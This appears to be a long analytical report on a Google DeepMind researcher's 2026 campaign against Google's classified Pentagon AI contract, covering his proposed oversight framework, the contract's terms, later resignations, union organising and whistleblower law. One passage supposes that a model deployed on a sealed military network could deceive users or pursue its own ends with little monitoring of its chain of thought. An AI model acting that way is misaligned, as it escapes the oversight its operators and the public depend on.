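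Turner's own essay is the main source on his campaign. Public evidence confirms parts of his account, such as Dean's signature on the court brief supporting Anthropic, but not what executives said or did in private. Turner warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly".

### Turner's appeals to Google's executives

In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and started a campaign to end those sales. He broadened it when the Pentagon began pressing the laboratories for unrestricted terms.

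He doubted that sit-ins, strikes or even the loss of a hundred ordinary research engineers would move Google. He first considered recruiting ten people who were hard to replace, then settled on Dean, who had been Google's 30th employee and had publicly criticised the immigration authorities.

In February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. According to Turner, none of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with him several weeks later.

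Turner also looked for support outside Google. At a conference in Paris on 25 February he approached Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to poll the members of the association behind the conference on a statement supporting Anthropic, and to do so before Anthropic's deadline if time permitted. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket", but the poll never took place.

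In March Turner recruited eight of the 18 Google employees who signed the brief, and asked Dean to sign. He urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name, but they did not. Senior managers kept telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He answered with a memo on the pressures that would make them accept one, including Google's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. The memo seems to have persuaded nobody, but Google did accept such a deal, as Turner had predicted.

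### The lunch with Dean and the message to Hassabis

Turner met Dean on 17 March. Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already agreed to resign, because Dean's 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons was incompatible with working on Gemini under an unrestricted contract. Several senior colleagues had signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner also brought a 25-page proposal for what Google should demand instead, so that Pichai could not satisfy Dean with vague promises.

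The proposal included a body to review military contracts, and Turner suggested that Dean lead it. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner discloses nothing else about the lunch.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable should have won at least one binding term. The lack of binding terms is weak evidence for this, since Dean might have argued hard in private and lost, or Google might have asked for binding terms that the Pentagon refused. Dean had left Google by early August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects the departure with the contract.

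On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they did not answer his first message, and after a reminder one of them passed him to junior colleagues. The junior staff liked the proposal but told him to expect no answer for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" language in every AI contract by 8 July, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He heard nothing more. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about.

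### How Turner's framework would have worked

Turner later published a version of the proposal that any AI company could adopt, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It contains two rules on how governments may use a company's AI and a procedure for checking contracts against those rules.

The rule on weapons requires "appropriate human control" over each engagement. An identifiable, accountable person must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to bystanders. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate breaks the rule even if a person approves every one. The reviewers would look at how many recommendations each officer handles, how long each decision takes, and how good the officer's information is. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 150 names would almost certainly not meet the requirement.

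This is stricter than Anthropic's red line, which allowed Claude to propose targets no matter how quickly an officer approved them. It also applies when the company's model is only one component of a targeting system.

The exceptions are fairly broad. The AI may fire automatically at missiles, munitions and drones already in flight towards the people or places it protects, but not at their launchers. This exception does not cover crewed aircraft, so the system could not shoot down an airliner on its own. The AI may also be used for logistics, planning and research, and for intelligence analysis that supports a human decision about a target.

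The rule on surveillance bars using the company's AI to search bulk data, including data bought from brokers, to build profiles or risk scores of people who are not already specific subjects of an investigation. Analyzing an individual American, or anyone on US soil, requires a judge's approval, even if an agency picked up the person's messages by accident while watching foreigners. OpenAI's amended clause arguably did not cover that case because it barred only "intentional" surveillance. Foreigners abroad get less protection. In a war zone, the military could use the AI to identify previously unknown people, but a person would have to control any attack on them.

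Under the framework, both rules depend on where the model runs. Targeting and profiling work would be allowed only on servers that the company can monitor and cut off within 72 hours. On a network with no outside connection, the military could use only narrow models for jobs such as translation. The company's researchers would first remove as many of those models' other abilities as they could, and the licence would expire after a year.

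Seven senior staff would review contracts. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with the public sector, and one from another field, such as the law of war. A contract would pass through these steps:

1. A research member judges whether the contract might involve targeting or profiling. If not, the company can sign it and the body reviews it afterwards.
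2. If it might, the body has ten working days to examine it before signing, and can take ten more. If it issues no finding or extension in time, the contract may proceed.
3. If the body finds that the contract breaks a rule, the company cannot proceed until the chief scientist or chief executive either starts to correct the problem or explains in writing why it should go ahead anyway.
4. If a majority of the body still disagrees, a yearly report to the company's AI staff counts the override. In a dispute over the weapons rule, five of the seven members can also send the matter to the board.

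An engineer assigned to a project could ask whether leadership had overridden the body and, if it had, could refuse to keep working on the project. Where a contract permitted all lawful uses, members of the body with security clearances would read the government's legal reasoning, and an auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

The body could not block a contract. It would decide only whether to remove or change the monitoring system. Turner relied on publicity inside the company, and required 30 days' notice, with disclosure of unresolved findings, before anyone could change or abolish the body. Such a rule would have prevented Google from dropping its limits overnight, as it did in February 2025. But staff would learn only how many times leadership had overruled the body, not why. They also had much less leverage by 2026 than in 2018.

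Turner also argued to Google's lawyers that agreeing would serve the company's own interests. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, an appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor over abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, even though it had worked under government direction. A careful review could help an AI supplier defend itself in a similar case. However, a written warning that the chief executive had ignored would be damaging evidence, so the framework puts a company lawyer in every meeting to keep the body's papers confidential.

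### Whether the Pentagon could have accepted it

Turner thinks the Pentagon would have refused, and the record supports him. Officials had already rejected two narrower limits from Anthropic. The power to suspend service within 72 hours would have posed the very danger that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had wrongly seen in Anthropic. The framework allows milder restrictions if a sudden cut-off would endanger people, but it leaves that decision to the company, so a general would have good reason not to plan a campaign around the software.

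Some of what Turner wanted was less far-fetched. The missile exception met the military's most urgent need for automatic fire. OpenAI says the Pentagon let it keep its models in the cloud, run its own classifiers and send cleared engineers, which is close to what Turner wanted for targeting work. A deal might have been possible on monitoring, but probably not on the legal documents, the auditor or the right to suspend.

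Google could, however, have created the review body without asking the Pentagon, except to give it access to classified material. The body could have recorded an objection to the contract that Google signed and told engineers that leadership had overruled it. The Pentagon's likely refusal is therefore a poor reason for ignoring that half of the proposal.

### The letter to Pichai

On 27 April, staff in DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified AI work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported more than 560 signatures, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 later that day. Over 20 of the signatories were directors or vice-presidents. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan of Fortune that the total was around a thousand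 by early May.

The signers wrote that "as people working on AI" they knew that these systems make mistakes and can centralise power, The Next Web reported. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among the harms they feared, but did not limit their objection to those. They argued mainly that harmful uses could occur on a classified network without Google knowing or being able to stop them, so the only sure way to prevent them was to "reject any classified workloads". They also warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

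The organisers told AFP that Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They considered such terms unenforceable because Pentagon policy does not let outsiders impose controls on its AI systems.

Turner signed the letter but thought it set the limit in the wrong place. His framework would have allowed a translation model on a classified network, which a blanket refusal rules out. But a refusal needs no auditor, because staff can see whether their company has signed a contract much more easily than whether an officer spent long enough checking a target.

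Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Turner learned of the signing from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms the next day.

### What the contract allows

Google has confirmed that it amended an existing Pentagon contract, but the full text is not public. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the first report of the terms relied on one anonymous source. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* reported that other people with knowledge of the deal confirmed the phrase about lawful purposes.

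The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters noted that classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting. Both are lawful work for a military, so Google accepted that its models could support decisions about strikes, although a model that ranks targets can contribute to killing the wrong person as surely as a model that fires the weapon.

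The next term is the only reported one that names uses to avoid. It says the AI system is not intended for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who says that this wording has no legal weight. In his reading, Google has told the Pentagon it would dislike such uses, but they would not breach the contract. To set an enforceable rule, the term would need wording such as "must not".

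Even with a binding verb, the contract would still have contained the phrase "appropriate human oversight". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, says the phrase does not necessarily mean that a person must step in between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate" either.

The contract also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The principle is unobjectionable, and Anthropic's chief executive had conceded nearly the same point, but this provision would weaken any attempt by Google to rely on the clause about weapons. If Google complained that officers were using Gemini in an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon could reply that the use was lawful and that Google had agreed not to veto it.

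Finally, Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Officials may want only fewer wrongful refusals, but Bullock told Nolan he reads the term as requiring Google to remove any filter that stops the government from doing something lawful. The wording about weapons is probably not binding, so the filters could have been the remaining barrier, but Google has agreed to change them.

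OpenAI's published terms differ in several ways:

| | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | "Will not" be used to direct them where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance |
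| Safety systems | Google helps to adjust filters on request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. That is fair for surveillance and control of the safety systems, but the gap on weapons is narrower than the wording suggests. OpenAI's clause binds the Pentagon mostly to rules it already had, while Google's describes a wider limit that isn't binding. Under either contract, officials could probably approve a drone that picks its own targets. Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract, and that the rest might undermine the assurances.

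Other law may not provide the protections the contract lacks. Pentagon AI deals reportedly use a flexible form of agreement that falls outside the government's main purchasing rules. Under such an agreement, Lawfare explains, a supplier has whatever protections it negotiated, subject to federal law.

### Why Google cannot watch a sealed network

Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would have "only API access". An API lets one program send requests to another. An ordinary customer's requests to Gemini go to Google's servers, where Google can scan them for misuse.

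Turner thinks the reassurance is misleading. He reasons that no commander would send secret plans to a company's commercial servers, so he guesses that Google places servers inside the government's own network, with no connection back to the company. The Pentagon would then have only API access, but Google would still see nothing. His guess is consistent with the rules for highly classified systems, which require isolation from commercial cloud services.

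On a sealed network, Google cannot detect forbidden uses. It also cannot detect its model's mistakes, a problem that gets less attention. Suppose Gemini mislabels a water tanker as a missile launcher once in every 200 requests, and 50 headquarters each send 20 requests. There would be about five errors in total, but most headquarters would see none, and the few that saw one might dismiss it as a fluke. A developer that could read all 1,000 requests would have a much better chance of noticing the pattern. Without that access, Google would learn of it only if someone inside the network collected the cases and was allowed to report them.

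Turner is also concerned about deception. Developers check whether a model is misleading its users partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning is not perfectly accurate, but it can reveal intentions that don't appear in the answer. Turner does not want Google engineers reading military secrets, but he fears that the armed forces will have no staff trained to check the reasoning themselves, so a model pursuing its own ends would be poorly overseen while it had access to powerful people and systems.

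The network is isolated for good reason, since this keeps foreign spies away from the same plans. The military could also train its own monitors, perhaps with help from the government's AI testing centre, as Turner hopes. Cleared engineers from the developer could do some of the monitoring on site. The isolation is therefore a strong argument against relying on a supplier's promise to watch for misuse, but a weaker one against any use of AI on classified networks.

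### Google's defence and Hassabis's

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the letter in a memo to staff on 28 April, the day after Google signed the contract. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*), but he did not directly confirm the contract. He argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, which cites the Financial Times.

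Google also told reporters that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google can hold this belief about how people should use AI under a contract that does not require the Pentagon to share it.

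Google had stronger arguments for signing. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so its refusal would not have kept capable models off classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements, including Google. The government had also tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work for refusing, and Google had far more government business to lose. These are good reasons to think refusal would have been costly, but they do not explain why Google got weaker terms than OpenAI, which had negotiated under the same threat.

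Hassabis's best-known defence of military work predates the contract. In an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said he did not think he had compromised. He said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. According to Claw Times, he told a staff meeting in January 2026 that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach and that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". His examples, according to TechSpot, were cybersecurity and biosecurity, which are much easier to defend than targeting.

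Hassabis's test for such work is that the benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm", as he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). Turner objects that this is not a principle, because a principle commits people before the benefits of breaking it become tempting. He also thinks a company can help democracies against China while refusing particular uses. Hassabis could reply that a fixed ban cannot anticipate every case, and that a rule written in 2018 might have kept Google from helping Ukraine defend itself. But under a contract that allows any lawful use, Google does not know what the uses will be, so it cannot weigh their benefits against their harms.

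Hassabis told his biographer that when he sold DeepMind, he first wanted protections that did not depend on trust, but later decided to build trust and keep a seat "at the table". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner asks what that influence has achieved. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse without outsiders being able to see it, but the reported contract contains no binding limit that Hassabis could point to.

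### The drone contest and the Pentagon's doubts about Google

On 28 April, as news of the contract spread, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed that Google had left a Pentagon contest offering $100 million in prizes for technology to direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry had advanced, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reported that the company also said it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective".

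Turner credits Google with an ethics review that is effective "at least sometimes". It could work here because the contest stated the product's purpose. Under the classified contract, no one has to tell the reviewers that an officer is using Gemini to plan a drone attack. Google can therefore decline to build a control system for a drone swarm and still unknowingly supply a model that helps to direct one.

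Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the drone swarm contest during its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), so entering did not show that a laboratory had no limits. Depending on the design, a person who commands a swarm by voice might still approve each attack.

The staff's protests also seem to have worried the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018. A former official said that Google employees' signatures on the court brief had added to the concern, and that some in the administration feared the company might "bow out again". Turner takes some credit for this, which is reasonable because he recruited many of the signers. But the report relied on unnamed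 sources, and Google signed the contract less than six weeks later, so the protests probably delayed it at most. They may even have made officials more eager for a clause that denies Google a veto.

### Turner's resignation

Turner criticised the contract on X as soon as the terms were known, writing that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He left Google on 9 June and published his essay on 15 July. He writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed, but that he could not do any more work after it did.

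On his last day, Turner used the DeepMind discussion channel where he had posted in support of Anthropic in February to challenge Hassabis's claim that Google's principles had not changed. In the essay, he tells colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge that they should explain how staying is consistent with it, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or leave. One could reasonably object that selling a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", because Google chose not to know what the Pentagon does with the model.

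In February he had reasoned that losing one research scientist would not change Google's mind. He resigned after the contract was signed, when he had no hope left of stopping it, because he did not want to keep working on Gemini under those terms. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no job when he published.

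## Later resignations, union organising and the limits on speaking out

At least two more Google employees resigned publicly after the company signed the classified contract that Turner had tried to stop. Both objected to military work more broadly than the February letters had, and one had been helping to organise a union at DeepMind.

### The resignations of Mayrhofer and Liguori

René Mayrhofer joined Google in 2017 as director of security for Android and later moved to a senior engineering role, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. On 18 May 2026 he told colleagues in a farewell note that he had no choice but to leave, TechSpot reported. Mayrhofer calls himself a pacifist. He also objected to Google's retreat from its carbon-neutral goals, so the headline of *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026)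 gives only part of his reasons. Because he worked on Android, his departure probably made no difference to the Pentagon's use of Gemini, but it showed that staff who didn't build the models objected too.

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in the week of 19 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday.

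In her resignation letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would "have a net positive impact on society". She told Biddle that she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people, or help build technology that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war".

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a narrower reason, that Google's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. Liguori may well hold both objections, but better oversight would address only one. If an officer carefully approved every strike, the signers of the February letter would have what they asked for, but Liguori would still be helping an army to kill. A more accurate model would not satisfy her either, since it could make a war easier to start or expand.

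In her letter, she also predicted that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "will definitely be a net evil". This claim is much harder to support than her objection to military work, because it requires weighing every civilian use of AI as well.

### "Trust is not Governance"

Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, publicly criticised the contract and said he was "ashamed" of it, according to People Matters. He titled one of his essays *Trust is not Governance*, and two colleagues made much the same complaint. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Liguori, while still employed, told Bloomberg that management had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. Turner objected to building "a world-reshaping technology on personal trust".

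Trust in a particular leader also lasts only while that person is in charge. In August, Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind to concentrate on what he called "the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Staff who had relied on his judgment about military work then had to rely on somebody else's. A written limit would have stayed in force unless Google changed it.

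### The union drive at DeepMind

Liguori took part in the union drive before she resigned. The London staff behind it want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Carroll (2026) reports in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* that one member joined because of concerns about AI "being used to empower authoritarianism" abroad and at home.

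In April, DeepMind staff who belong to the Communication Workers Union voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. Of those who voted, 98% were in favour, but the ballot did not measure support among other staff. On 5 May the staff asked DeepMind to recognise both that union and another, Unite. Two weeks later DeepMind refused but offered talks through ACAS, a public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

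The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, quotes union official John Chadfield as saying that management had "refused to come to the table". DeepMind did send representatives to several meetings, but they were personnel staff, and this was what Chadfield objected to. DeepMind's spokesman, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

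If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the committee can make it do so if the staff vote in favour. Before a ballot, the committee must be satisfied that the union has enough support. It may also have to decide which employees the union would negotiate for, a group known as the bargaining unit. Wikimedia Foundation staff in Britain had a hearing on that question alone in October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

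The result can depend on which staff the bargaining unit includes. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people in DeepMind's product teams (55%) support the union. If the committee added 400 colleagues from other teams, only 50 of whom supported it, the union would have 600 supporters out of 1,400 (about 43%) and would probably lose.

Steinhorn reported on 1 December that staff would vote soon and that the unions would need more votes in favour than against. The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 people in the office will take part. If exactly half did, 301 votes in favour would be enough. That result would bind DeepMind just as a much larger majority would, but a union with the proven support of only a quarter of the staff would find it hard to threaten a strike.

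A change in the law may help the organisers reach workers who have not joined. At the end of October, British unions gained the right to speak to non-members, according to Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google quickly agreed to let Prospect, a union that is not part of the DeepMind application, recruit in its British offices. Allowing recruitment commits Google to much less than bargaining with unions would.

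### What a recognised union could demand

Even if the unions won the ballot, DeepMind would not have to discuss Pentagon contracts with them. In May the company described the unions' request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues that staff may negotiate only on these matters, not on which contracts they work on. British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays when the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, though an employer can agree to bargain on other matters.

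The staff could press for that agreement by striking, but British law protects a union from being sued only if the dispute is mainly about employment. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking the broadcast of football's FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, because it considered the boycott a political protest. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

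Parliament has since narrowed the definition, but the distinction still matters for DeepMind. A right to refuse military projects is a condition of employment, so the unions could probably defend a strike over it. A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract would be much riskier. Chadfield's call for Google to "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts", quoted in Computer Weekly, is closer to the demand for cancellation.

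A right of refusal would also have limits, because few people who improve Gemini have a separate military project to refuse. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust safety filters at the government's request, and the right would matter more to the people who do that work. If everyone with the necessary skills refused, Google would have to hire someone else or explain the delay to the Pentagon.

Liguori thinks staff have considerable power because systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, and the laboratories "cannot afford strikes". Steinhorn's other sources, two anonymous DeepMind employees who support the union, say the company worries about losing researchers and has not made layoffs in years. A strike could delay the next model, but it would have less effect on a copy already installed on a sealed military network, which would keep running without the strikers. Google also employs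 many AI researchers outside London, who would not be in the bargaining unit.

Concern about job security may draw more workers into a union than opposition to military work does. In July, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is several times the number who signed the April letter against classified work. The petition's signers could make a union stronger, but they might prefer it to use its bargaining power to protect their jobs.

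### Contracts, shares and visas

For many employees, the first limit on speaking out is the agreement they have signed. A confidentiality clause bars them from disclosing facts, such as the results of an internal test in which Gemini confused two vehicles, while a non-disparagement clause bars criticism even when all the facts are public. Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers when she left, and Steinhorn reports that it forbids them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company.

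Liguori researched other frontier laboratories and found none with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had used something similar, and in 2024 it stopped threatening to cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now considering changing its clause, including in existing contracts, because of Liguori's campaign. The change would matter to employees who leave as well as those who stay, because a resignation is a weak protest if the person cannot explain it.

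Leaving is expensive because technology companies pay part of a salary in shares that employees receive over several years, and those who leave early usually forfeit the rest. An engineer with £300,000 of shares due in equal parts over three years would lose the whole sum by resigning today, or £200,000 by resigning in a year. But by then the company will probably have granted more shares, so the loss from leaving may never become small.

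Some employees can afford to lose their jobs. Zora, an organiser whom Google dismissed, told former colleagues in *GBye From Zora* that they had enough savings not to need work immediately, though not enough to stop working for good. Zora had begun organising during the Maven protest and had long expected to be at odds with management. A colleague with a mortgage and no savings may hold the same opinions and keep quiet, so the number of employees who speak out may understate how many object.

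For foreign staff, the right to stay in the country may also depend on the job. In the United States, an engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Google dismissed employees over the 2024 sit-ins, and some foreign workers who lose their jobs for protesting could have to move their families abroad.

Classification limits what employees with direct knowledge of military use can say. An engineer with a security clearance may see how officers use Gemini but could go to prison for describing it to a reporter, while colleagues without a clearance can talk about the contract but do not know what the military does with the model. The public therefore hears mainly from employees who cannot observe the risks they discuss.

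### Whistleblower law and lawful conduct

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes or specific dangers. They are poorly suited to a dispute about any lawful use, in which staff often complain that the law permits too much.

British law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe it shows a danger to somebody's health or safety and believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. Nobody needs to have broken the law, and the danger can be abroad. A DeepMind engineer whose tests showed that Gemini often misidentified targets might qualify for protection, particularly if the engineer told the company first. An engineer who took the results straight to a newspaper would have to meet stricter conditions.

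The law does not protect an engineer who simply thinks that Google should not work for armies, because that is an opinion and not the kind of information the law covers. It also does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act. It overrides a non-disparagement clause only where the clause would prevent a protected disclosure.

American law protects only some laboratory staff who speak out. One federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. It does not protect disclosures to the press. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some laboratory employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of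 the federal government, which is what opponents of the Pentagon contracts are worried about.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill went to the committee responsible for labour. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

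Even that bill might not help an engineer who learns that officers approve a model's targets in 20 seconds each. The engineer could call this a danger to public safety, but the Pentagon could answer that it had approved the system under its own rules, and that "public safety" does not cover people in a foreign war zone. Congress could settle this by naming military AI in the bill and giving cleared employees a secure way to report concerns about it.

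### Leaving or staying

A resignation is better evidence than a signature that someone objects strongly. Someone with mild doubts may sign a letter, but is unlikely to give up £300,000 of shares over them. A letter with 600 signatures is better evidence of how many people object.

But resigning also removes objectors from the company. If ten members of a team of 50 oppose a contract and all ten resign, Google can replace them with people who took the job knowing about the contract, and nobody on the team will be left to object when the next dispute begins. Liguori left about three weeks before the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, so the union she helped to build will not have her vote in the ballot.

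A threat to resign can influence a decision that management has yet to make, but Mayrhofer, Turner and Liguori all left after Google had signed, and Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI after its agreement. None of these departures is known to have changed a military contract. Liguori's departure may still affect the non-disparagement clause, because DeepMind can concede on that without losing a customer.

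*Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, one of several defections that raised doubts about Google's ability to keep up in AI. Kahn does not connect these departures with military work. Losing a leading scientist to a rival hurts Google more than losing a less prominent objector, but it puts no pressure on Google over its Pentagon contract unless the scientist cites the contract as the reason for leaving.

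The argument for staying is that employees can influence decisions from inside. Managers soon stop listening to employees who fight every decision, so it can make sense for employees to accept one defeat and save their influence for a dispute they can still win. Insiders may also be the only people who notice when a safety filter becomes weaker. Somebody also has to be at OpenAI to build the protections that Boaz Barak hopes for there.

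In the version of his essay that Transformer published, Turner answers, "What steering?" He thinks the Pentagon contract may have been the clearest red line that Gemini will ever face, so staff who could not win a concession over it are unlikely to win one later. He adds that when people pledge not to support autonomous weapons, but stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants those weapons, they teach everyone they negotiate with to discount such pledges.

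That is a strong argument against staying quietly in the hope of future influence, especially for senior people who signed the 2018 pledge. It is weaker for junior staff, who never had a say in the contract and whose departure Google would hardly notice. It also does not apply well to people who stay to organise. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn are asking for a contractual right to refuse work, and they can bargain for it only while they work there.
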